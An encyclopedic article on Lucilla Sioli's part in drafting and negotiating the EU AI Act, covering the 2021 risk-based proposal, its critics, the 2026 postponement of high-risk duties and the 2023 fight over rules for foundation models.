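# Lucilla Sioli and the drafting and negotiation of the EU AI Act

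## Sioli's directorate and the April 2021 proposal

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for selling AI in sensitive fields such as medicine and hiring, and leaves most other uses unrestricted. It also covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots, which the original proposal had no rules for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, made that proposal on 21 April 2021. It was drafted by officials in the directorate of Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's Director for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry. Sioli still held that post in December 2023, when negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, reached a deal.

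Sioli is an economist with doctorates from Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and she has worked for the Commission since 1997, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, a profile on the website of the Brussels think tank CERRE. She previously headed the Digital Economy and Skills unit, where, according to Atos' *EU en AI*, an interview with her in Dutch, she was responsible for an index of member states' digital performance. Her directorate belonged to DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. Besides AI rules, it handled semiconductor policy, including the EU's Chips Act, and supported research in robotics, photonics and microelectronics. Since June 2024 she has headed the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the rules for general-purpose models, an appointment reported in Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*.

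### What a director can decide

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act, compared the two bodies to a two-chamber assembly in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024). Each body first settles its own amendments. Their negotiators then meet in trilogues, closed sessions where Commission officials help them agree on wording, and both bodies vote on the result.

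A director runs the staff who study the options, write the drafts and explain them to outsiders. Only the Commissioners, the politicians who head the institution, can adopt a proposal, which they do together before it passes to Parliament and the Council. In August 2025, when companies wanted to postpone the Act's high-risk rules, Sioli said in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) that the date was part of the law, so the Commission could only propose a new one and the co-legislators would decide.

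The draft also had to pass the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's studies of a planned law's effects. The board met to discuss the AI study on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion. Officials revised the study substantially, and the board approved it on 21 March 2021, a month before publication, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal.

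### Who did what

Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president for digital policy, and Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, presented the proposal to the public. DG CNECT answered to Breton, and Roberto Viola was its director-general. Sioli worked under Viola, and Kilian Gross, who headed the AI policy unit A/2, worked under her. According to ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross*, that unit drafted the policy paper that preceded the law and then proposed the legal framework. IAPP's *Kilian Gross*, a later biography, adds that the unit followed the negotiations until the Act's adoption.

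Several people have a claim to have led the work. Berlucchi's *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, an article for Università Cattolica, where Sioli studied, says she "led the work on the AI Act" under Breton's political guidance. OECD's *Gabriele Mazzini* credits Mazzini with designing the proposal, leading its drafting and serving as principal adviser in the negotiations. Samila's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* calls him its "chief architect and lead author", while European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini* credits him only with having "co-drafted" it.

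These sources are speaker biographies and friendly introductions, which often give credit generously, so their choice of verbs is weak evidence of who did what. Their accounts are still compatible, since a director leads by assigning the work and answering for it to the politicians, and a team leader by getting the articles written. The minutes of a September 2021 meeting, at which the European Ombudsman's staff asked the Commission to explain the proposal, give a glimpse of the arrangement in practice (European Ombudsman, 2021). DG CNECT sent a head of unit, a head of sector and legal officers, and the minutes list no director on the Commission's side. Officials from the justice, home affairs and personnel departments also attended.

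None of these accounts traces a particular article, definition or risk class to Sioli personally, but two texts from the days after the proposal's publication carry her name. Sioli (2021), in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, presented the proposal in slides for a 23 April webinar at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Sioli and Viola (2021), in *European Commission*, explained it a week later on the Italian site Agenda Digitale, but readers cannot tell her views there from those of Viola, her superior.

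### From the 2018 strategy to the proposal

The Commission's early work on AI relied on voluntary measures. It published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and agreed a plan with the member states that December. It also set up a 52-member expert group that year, which wrote ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and revised them after more than 500 submissions on the draft. The Commission endorsed the guidelines' key requirements in April 2019. Over 350 organisations tried out a checklist that turned these requirements into practical questions.

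The step to binding law was political. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in her programme as Commission president for 2019 to 2024, and the Commission followed with a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for comment, on 19 February 2020. It outlined a risk-based approach, in which duties would depend on the risk posed by each use of AI. The consultation ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions, including 352 from business and 406 from individuals. The Commission reported that most respondents preferred the risk-based approach to blanket rules for all AI, though several warned against overregulation and conflicting obligations. In October 2020 Parliament adopted its own draft law on AI ethics, and the heads of government asked the Commission to determine clearly which applications should count as high-risk.

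Officials compared options that ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. They chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. In the interview with Atos, before the proposal came out, Sioli had said that new rules would apply to AI with higher risks, and gave a safety assessment for robots as an example. The requirements came largely from the expert group's guidelines. On 4 May 2021 she told an American audience that the new package "makes the EU's AI principles implementable and usable", as quoted in EEAS's *EU-U.S. in the 'Pilot Episode’ of AI* (2021). Euronews (2021) reported that the text took three years of work, during which the technology industry ran lobbying campaigns.

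### The proposal in Sioli's slides

Sioli began with the definition. An AI system was software that uses one of the techniques on an attached list and, for goals that humans set, produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. She said the aim was to cover all AI, from machine learning to older symbolic programs, which follow rules written by people. Most respondents to the consultation had wanted a narrow definition, but falling under the definition did not by itself bring any duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, gives spam filters as an example of AI on which the draft imposed no duties.

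The duties depended on the level of risk. The Commission's memorandum distinguished three levels. Sioli's slides split the lowest into two, making four, and gave an example for each of the top three.

| Class | Sioli's example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Prohibition |
| High risk | Recruitment, medical devices | Requirements and a check before sale |
| Specific transparency duties | Bots that could pass for people | Duty to inform |
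| Minimal or no risk | None given | No restrictions |

The classes could overlap, so that a high-risk system might also have to tell people that they were dealing with a machine.

She gave more vivid examples for the prohibitions. One was an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to drive for longer than is safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. Another was a talking doll that coaxes a child into dangerous games. She illustrated social scoring with a system that identifies children as at risk because their parents divorced or missed a doctor's appointment. The fourth ban covered live facial recognition by police in public places, but police could still use it to search for victims, to avert terrorism or a threat to life, and to pursue serious crimes, if a judge or an independent authority agreed beforehand.

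The core of the proposal was its rules for high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed assessment by an outside body under EU law. It was also high-risk if it had a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight fields, including education, employment, policing, border control and the courts. The annex listed specific uses within each field, so a system used in employment was not automatically high-risk. The Commission could later add uses within the eight fields, but not new fields.

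Both routes depended on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states for it. The provider is the company or body that develops the system and places it on the market. The European Commission took the concept of intended purpose from product safety law, where a manufacturer declares what a product is for and is responsible for its safety in that use.

### A recruitment tool, step by step

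Sioli's slides show five steps to the CE marking, by which a provider declares that a product meets EU requirements. A company that has built software to rank job applicants by their CVs, for example, would follow these steps.

The company first has to determine whether the software is high-risk. Annex III covered AI for "screening or filtering applications", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's labour-law critique *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*. A tool sold for that purpose therefore counts as high-risk. If the company sold the same text-matching code to libraries to sort their catalogues, it would have no high-risk duties.

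Next the company must make the design and its own quality management meet the requirements. Its training data must be relevant and representative. Data from an employer that has mostly hired men could teach the software to prefer men. In an interview with Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Mazzini cited a hiring system at Amazon as a past case of bias. The company must also write technical documentation, build in logs, give employers usable instructions, and test for accuracy and security. A recruiter must be able to oversee the ranking, which in practice means having the time and authority to overrule it. The company must run a risk management process throughout.

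The third step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. The provider of a recruitment tool carries it out itself. The Commission's officials told the European Ombudsman that self-assessment applied to everything in Annex III except remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance. Sioli's public descriptions sometimes overstated what the proposal required of recruitment software. She and Viola wrote that regulated applications should face "a third party control", and she later told an audience at Università Cattolica, by Berlucchi's account, that hiring applications "must be certified". Both phrases better describe the rules for a medical device. In 2025 she told CSIS that the assessment is mostly self-assessment.

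The company then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and enters the tool in a public EU database. After that, it can sell the tool anywhere in the EU.

After the sale, the employer has to follow the instructions, keep a person in charge and report serious incidents. The provider has to monitor how the tool performs, and repeat the assessment if it changes the tool's intended purpose or alters the tool in a way that affects compliance. A rejected applicant has no part in the five steps, but could complain to the authorities that supervise the market, or to a data protection or equality body, which could then demand the documentation. The Commission had its own interest in the case, since the proposal also covered EU institutions and Commission officials told the Ombudsman's staff that they were researching AI to match CVs with job descriptions.

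### Fitting AI rules to product law

Recruitment software was in one respect the easy case because, unlike medical devices, industrial robots, cars and aircraft, it had no product safety regime of its own. Sioli and Viola wrote that readers had not fully grasped how the proposal related to those regimes, and that reaching an answer had taken "several months".

The difficulty was that the EU regulates products in two ways. Under what Sioli and Viola called the "new regime", which covers medical devices, machinery and toys, a law sets general safety principles and leaves the technical detail to standards or to the manufacturer's own solutions. Under the "old regime", which covers motor vehicles and aviation, the law itself contains the detailed technical provisions.

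General requirements for AI fit easily into the first kind of law. For example, if software that reads scans is a safety component of a medical device, and device law already requires an outside assessment, the AI requirements apply directly to the software. The manufacturer shows compliance with them in the same procedure as for the rest of the device. Device law still governs the safety of the whole product, including how the software fits into it. The Commission proposed a new machinery regulation on the same day as the AI Act, and it followed the same approach.

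The proposal would not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the Commission would have to take the AI requirements into account when it next adopted detailed rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. Until then, the Act would impose no new requirements on AI in a car's brakes. When a product came under the AI requirements thus depended more on the structure of older legislation than on the danger involved, and a CV-ranking tool would be covered before a braking system. However, cars and aircraft already needed official approval under their own detailed rules, while recruitment software had nothing comparable.

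## Her case for regulating uses of AI by risk, and the objections

Sioli's defence of the Act starts from the fact that the same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. At Università Cattolica, after lawmakers had approved the Act, she said that the level of risk "depends on the context in which the technology is used", as Berlucchi reports. For example, a mistake by text-matching code might misfile a library book, but the same mistake in hiring software could lose an applicant a job. A law that regulated the code itself would have to burden the library or leave the applicant unprotected. Vestager gave the same reason on the day the Act was proposed. Liboreiro's *'The higher the risk, the stricter the rule'* quotes her as saying that the framework looks at "what AI is used for and how it is used".

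In the same talk Sioli explained why the risky uses need rules. She called AI a black box that works by calculating probabilities, which makes its behaviour hard to foresee. It also learns from data about human experience, so it can violate people's rights. Developers therefore have to design and train it to keep those risks low.

Regulating uses can also limit a law's scope. Sioli and Viola wrote in April 2021 that the proposal regulated less than 10% of current AI applications and set only five requirements for them. They argued that a fixed list of high-risk uses limits uncertainty because developers can check whether their product is on it. They expected the list to change before the law applied, and compared the regulation to a slow-release medicine because the law set out general principles and the technical detail would follow.

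Their economic argument was that rules increase demand. Customers hesitate to buy a technology they cannot judge, and a check before sale gives them a reason to trust it. A startup that followed the rules would also gain an advantage abroad. Sioli still held this view in August 2025, when she told CSIS there was "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation". She added that the Act exempts research and development, and that the alternative to one EU law might be "27 AI Acts", one for each member state.

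Commission officials had made the same point about national laws in the impact assessment that accompanied the proposal. They expected member states to legislate if the EU did not, and cited an estimate by Parliament's research service that a common framework could add €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP by 2030. That estimate compared common rules on AI ethics with separate national ones, so it supports having a single EU law but is not evidence for the particular duties in the AI Act.

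At Università Cattolica, Sioli had been less categorical about innovation. She said writing the law was "very complicated" because defending rights can conflict with having innovative technologies available. Her two statements are consistent if the Act resolved that conflict. Civil-society groups thought the Act gave too little protection, and companies thought it cost too much.

### How much AI the rules cover

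Sioli and Viola gave no source for their figure of "less than 10%", and nobody had counted high-risk systems at the time. Their figure falls within the range in the impact assessment, where Commission officials had estimated that the requirements would concern "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications. The officials reasoned that high-risk uses would be exceptional, but acknowledged that they could not be precise because the list of such uses was still undecided. They needed a percentage to work out the total cost. They calculated that compliance would cost at most about €3 billion in 2025 if it applied to every AI system in the EU, so the high-risk share would cost between €100 million and €500 million.

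Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, challenged the figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). He quoted a study that the Commission had commissioned, whose researchers had assumed that high-risk systems made up 10% of AI investment, rather than 10% of applications, and had added that "the actual proportion is unknown". The proportion would depend on the legal definition and on how companies reacted, since a developer might drop a product to escape the rules. Voss suggested that up to 35% of the European economy could be affected. That number is the combined output of the sectors in which high-risk uses occur. It includes work done without AI and AI uses that are not on the high-risk list, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of AI systems that are high-risk.

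appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to replace these assumptions with a count. For appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), its staff took 106 AI systems from a public library of examples, spread over ten business functions such as purchasing, customer service and human resources. They put up to four questions to each system: whether it met the draft law's definition of AI, whether it fell within the law's scope, whether the law would ban it, and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They worked from the Commission's proposal and the amendments then under discussion.

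They classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. They could not classify the remaining 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The share also varied by function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk.

The unclear cases matter for Sioli and Viola's claim that a list gives developers certainty, because a list helps a developer only if its terms are clear. Specialists who had built a method for applying the terms could not classify two systems in five. Software that predicts when a machine will fail, for example, often runs outside the machine, and appliedAI could not decide whether it was a safety component. The draft also covered AI that allocates tasks to workers, but did not make clear whether recommending a task counted.

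The sample limits what the percentages can show. appliedAI chose examples from public sources, left out most AI built into products or specific to one industry, and counted each system once, however many companies used it. The initiative works with companies that have an interest in lighter rules. It also reported from discussions with the European institutions that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk, which would bring the result close to the top of the Commission's range.

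*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, is the newest count and uses the final Act. It covers 2,451 uses of AI, collected from the public descriptions of 628 German startups. A language model first classified the uses, and legal experts reviewed the results. Each startup then received the class of its riskiest use. Of the 559 startups that could be classified, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, and 48.3% were low-risk.

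The Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% was a share of applications, but the institute counted companies when it concluded that the estimate does not hold for German AI startups. A startup with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, such uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451 uses in the dataset. The true share could be much higher, but the published result is compatible with the Commission's range. The result is better evidence of how many startups will bear the costs of the high-risk rules, and a quarter is a substantial share.

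In 2025 Sioli used another unit when she told CSIS that "90 percent of the artificial intelligence market is not regulated". She did not say whether she measured the market by sales, products or companies. Her claim is also broader than the 2021 statement if "regulated" includes transparency duties, which her slides had listed as a separate class. More than half of the startups that the institute could classify had some duty under the Act. Her claim that heavy duties fall on a minority of uses is plausible, but no published count establishes the 10% figure.

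### Facial recognition and the protection of rights

The critics who wanted stronger protection focused on the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by the police. Liboreiro reports that European Digital Rights, an association of civil-liberties groups, called the exceptions "highly worrying" on the day of the proposal. More than 60 organisations were already campaigning against biometric surveillance under the name Reclaim Your Face. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on anyone using AI to recognise people in public spaces.

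In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described three gaps in the ban. It applied only to live identification, so the police could still run the software on recorded footage of a protest the next day. It applied only to law enforcement, not to a company or health authority scanning a crowd. And it covered only use, so a European firm could still sell abroad a system that the police could not lawfully use at home. The bans on manipulation and social scoring also covered sale.

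Sioli and Viola rejected the charge that the proposal permitted mass surveillance. They wrote that many countries' constitutions and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already prohibited it. They added that the final text, unlike a leaked earlier draft, made clear that the police could use the technology only to identify specific people they were looking for. They said the exceptions had "very stringent requirements" and that national parliaments could narrow them further. They described the result as a balance between those who wanted more AI for security and the civil-rights groups that wanted to ban it altogether.

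Their appeal to existing law is more convincing for companies than for the police. Under the GDPR, a shop or stadium that wants to scan faces generally needs either a specific national law or the consent of every person who walks past, which it cannot get in practice. These requirements largely prevent private use. The police are covered by a separate EU directive. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that facial recognition has been easier to authorise under that directive, and that national courts have not read it as a complete ban. The GDPR therefore gives little protection in the cases that the exceptions covered.

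The exceptions could have been narrow or broad, depending on how the authorities applied them. One covered suspects in any crime that allowed a European arrest warrant and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years, which includes far more than terrorism. Each "individual use" needed prior approval, but the proposal did not define the term. It could have meant one search for one missing child, or a standing search for everyone on a list of missing children. The draft also did not explicitly require governments to publish how many approvals they gave. A city that wants to find a missing child by live facial recognition must first install a camera network that can identify everybody.

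Sioli and Viola had a stronger point about national parliaments, because the exceptions could apply only in a member state that had passed a law allowing them. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament in the Greens/EFA group, overstated the proposal's effect when he said it would bring facial recognition in public spaces "to the entire European Union". Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live use without exceptions, but the final Act kept a list of them.

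The checks on permitted systems were also weaker than Sioli and Viola described. Remote biometric identification was the only use in Annex III that needed an outside assessment, and even there a provider could assess its own system if it followed harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission hoped to have the standards ready before the Act applied, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that outside assessors might never have any work under the Act. Assessors would keep their role under other laws, such as those on medical devices.

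The two scholars expected the standards bodies to do much of the real rule-making. To write a standard on bias in hiring software, these bodies would have to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which is a political question. Consumer groups often lack the money and expertise that companies have to take part in such work. The European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

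They found that the published proposal had similarly weakened the rules on human oversight. The leaked draft required providers to specify measures that would let staff disregard a system's output without fear of negative consequences, and it required the organisations using the system to follow those measures. The published proposal let each organisation decide how to arrange oversight. A recruiter whose manager expects them to accept the software's ranking has little practical power to overrule it, and the proposal did not directly require the employer to change that.

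### Costs, late standards and the 2026 postponement

Companies accepted ranking uses by risk more readily than the duties attached to high-risk uses. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, praised the approach on the day of the proposal, but its director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, doubted whether founders in high-risk areas would "launch their business in Europe".

Estimates of the cost of compliance differed widely, mainly because some included setting up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for how a provider designs, tests and monitors its products. Commission officials calculated in the impact assessment that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if it needed an outside check. Voss objected that a provider must also have a quality management system, and that setting one up costs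 at least €400,000. For a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, that would be 40% of a year's profit. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that counting this cost would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

The reply is convincing for a manufacturer of medical devices, which needs a quality management system anyway, but much less so for a new company that sells recruitment software. The appliedAI Institute for Europe points out that the Commission's own support study put the first-year cost for a business with 50 employees and one product at €216,000 to €319,000. The study's researchers warned that the initial expense could "effectively impose an entry barrier". The officials nevertheless concluded in the impact assessment that the rules would create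 no such barrier for small firms, though they conceded a few paragraphs later that the costs might discourage some of them from entering certain markets.

The officials were also more cautious than Sioli about trust. They expected higher costs to make AI projects less attractive and greater trust to make them more attractive, and wrote that the overall result would depend on which effect was larger. As an example of a trade-off, they wrote that recruitment software might be profitable only if its provider did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. In that case, they argued, the right to equal treatment should come before the lost business. This is a stronger defence of the law than the claim that no trade-off exists, because it still holds if the rules turn out to be expensive.

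As evidence that the Act had not deterred investors, Sioli told CSIS that more than 76 groups had expressed interest in building AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. Their interest shows demand for computing power, but the public sector will pay part of the cost, and it is little evidence of whether the Act has made customers trust AI more. The evidence from companies is mixed. In 2023, vendors told appliedAI that customers were already reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. Its sister institute later found no difference in private funding between startups in different risk classes, though it cautioned that the finding was only descriptive.

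In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, endorses risk-based regulation but argues that important provisions of the Act depart from it. Regulating by risk in the full sense means using evidence to judge how likely and how serious a harm is, and weighing it against the technology's benefits. The Act instead sorts systems into categories fixed in advance, with little empirical support for the boundaries between them and no weighing of benefits. A hiring tool that ranks ten applicants a year can therefore fall into the same category as one that ranks a million.

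Sioli and Viola had defended the fixed list because it gives certainty, and the disagreement is partly about how much accuracy to give up for that. Assessing each system individually would match duties to risks more closely, but every provider would have to argue its case without being sure of the result. The list is therefore a reasonable choice where its terms are clear, but in many of appliedAI's cases they are not, and companies get neither accuracy nor certainty. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk only in May 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

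Sioli disputed the wider complaint that regulation explains why Europe trails the United States in AI, arguing that the cause is older. She told CSIS that Europe's markets remain fragmented, especially for capital and employment, which makes it hard for a new company to grow across borders. The largest digital platforms therefore arose in the United States, along with the cloud computing and data that AI developers need. The timing supports her, since the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply and so cannot have caused the existing gap. They could still widen it, and a company that already struggles with 27 capital markets has less money to spend on compliance.

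The standards were supposed to keep that expense down. In 2021 Sioli and Viola wrote that standards would make it easier for developers to meet their obligations, and the Commission expected the first ones in 2024 or 2025. They mattered most to small firms, which could follow a ready-made specification instead of working out what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant. In August 2025 Sioli told CSIS that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until the end of that month to report on their progress. Companies were asking for a delay because they did not think the standards would be ready by 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. She said the Commission was still assessing the matter.

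The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

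The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the adoption. The delay gives providers of software that ranks job applicants another 16 months before the Act requires them to test it for bias, although discrimination remains illegal.

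EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". This confirms part of the industry's complaint, as well as Sioli and Viola's view that companies would need standards. It also shows the risk of a law that leaves so much of its detail to bodies whose timetable lawmakers do not control. The lawmakers kept the principle of regulating by risk and used it to correct the Act's definition of a safety component, which they said could extend the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". On this point they agreed with Ebers that the original text had departed from the principle.

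The new definition of a safety component excludes AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency. Lawmakers also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act. The Commission is instead to add the AI requirements through the machinery law, much as in the 2021 proposal's approach to cars and aircraft.

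## How general-purpose AI entered the Act, and what Sioli said in 2023

The 2021 proposal based duties on a system's intended purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. The same model can write a birthday greeting, summarise a medical report or rank job applicants. Such AI is therefore hard to fit into any of the Act's risk classes, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

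The proposal therefore applied only once someone gave such a model a purpose. If a software firm built a CV-ranking tool on a model it rented from OpenAI, the firm became the provider of a high-risk system. It then had to meet the requirements for training data and documentation, although only OpenAI knew what data had gone into the model. Most of the later drafts tried to close this gap, but they differed on whether the model's developer should merely help its customers comply or have duties of its own.

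### From the Slovenian draft to Parliament's Article 28b

The member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, and three presidencies in a row rewrote this part of the law. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's briefing, describes their changes. In the second half of 2021, Slovenia added an Article 52a, which confirmed that general-purpose AI as such lay outside the Act. Duties would begin only when someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. France then proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency went further and wanted such AI to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

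The Council of the EU adopted the governments' common position on 6 December 2022. It called for risk management, transparency and cybersecurity requirements, among others, for general-purpose AI that might have high-risk uses, starting 18 months after the Act's entry into force. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that the Commission would later define the extent of these requirements in implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers that a law gives it.

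OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and in March Reuters' *AI vs EU* (2023) reported that such tools were complicating work on the law. Breton's first response stayed close to the Council's position. According to a Reuters report carried by VOA, he wanted OpenAI to work with companies that built high-risk systems on its technology so that they could comply. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, expected governments to go further. He said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in autumn 2022 the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, and that "the reality has changed" since.

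Parliament adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023. A new Article 28b put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, Parliament's term for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The duties applied whatever the risk class of the eventual use. Developers would have to register their models in an EU database, with details of their capabilities, foreseeable risks and any risks left unaddressed. Developers of models that generate content would also have to make sure users knew a machine had produced it, build in safeguards against unlawful material and publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted works used in training (Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

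Parliament reasoned that the law should cover the whole chain from model to finished product, according to Gstrein and colleagues, who cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss. A bias in a language model, for instance, can be corrected during development, before it spreads to every product built on the model. Supporters of this view also compared foundation models to wholesale telecoms, on which retail services depend, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

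The amendment treated a small laboratory and OpenAI alike. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argued that applying every duty in full to every developer was unnecessary and might entrench the firms already ahead, since they could best afford to comply. This objection still allowed for binding rules on models if the heaviest fell on the largest developers, and the negotiators took that approach in the autumn.

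### Tiers and the walk-out of 10 November

At a trilogue on 2 and 3 October 2023, Commission officials orally proposed "a two-tier compromise solution" for foundation models, according to a report by the French news service Contexte, quoted in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and those with a significant impact might also need outside audits. An unnamed Commission source said size could be a criterion for distinguishing the two groups. Gulf News reported that negotiators gave the idea preliminary backing later that month, partly to spare start-ups.

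Spain, which held the Council presidency, turned the two tiers into three before the next trilogue on 24 October. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by an industry association and three AI companies, describes the plan:

| Tier | Who would be in it | How to identify them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All foundation models | No threshold |
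| 2 | "Very capable" foundation models | Computing power |
| 3 | Widely used general-purpose systems | Number of business or retail users |

Developers in the first tier would document their models, evaluate them on benchmarks and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The second tier would add red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The association accepted tiers but wanted to base them on whether a model was open or closed. Developers who published a model and the documents about its risks would have only basic duties, while those who kept them secret would need outside testing before release.

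According to Taylor Wessing, Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules for everyone after the October trilogue, and on 5 November the Spanish presidency put forward a draft. Under the draft, every developer of a foundation model would have to supply technical documentation and proof that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself, which would give it a vote. On 7 November the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce the duties for these models, with a right to demand access to them, according to Akin Gump's *Further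 Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

France and Germany then objected to the whole design. They argued that the law should be based on the risk posed by AI systems rather than by the models underneath, according to Mangin in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. They also had an industrial reason, since France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were developing their own models and feared that the rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors. Taylor Wessing dates the reversal to 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party.

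The next day, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on the subject because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate, Table.Media reported. Zenner, who was there, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the Act's chances that Friday at "maybe 0% or 10%".

### The French, German and Italian paper

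On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. Its central claim, quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, was that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. Vestager and Sioli had defended the original proposal with much the same argument. The three governments concluded that the law should regulate general-purpose systems and their uses, and leave the models to a code of conduct.

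France, Germany and Italy called their proposal "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update*, 2023). Developers would have to publish a technical data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would draw up guidelines. Developers would face no penalties at first. The governments would consider a system of sanctions only after systematic breaches of the code and an analysis of what had gone wrong, according to extracts from a Euractiv report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*.

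A Parliament official, speaking anonymously, called the paper "a declaration of war" in the same report. Voss, who had attacked the Commission's cost estimates a year earlier, rejected it too. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was asking for exactly those. Both sides wanted developers to disclose how their models worked, but they disagreed mainly on whether an authority could punish a developer who failed to do so. A code without penalties would have cost Mistral less, but the CV-ranking firm would have had no sure way to get information from a supplier that refused to give it.

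Three days before the paper appeared, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work with Tudorache, had mentioned another option, which was to leave the rules for models out of the Act and settle them later through implementing acts. He said this was "not the desired scenario".

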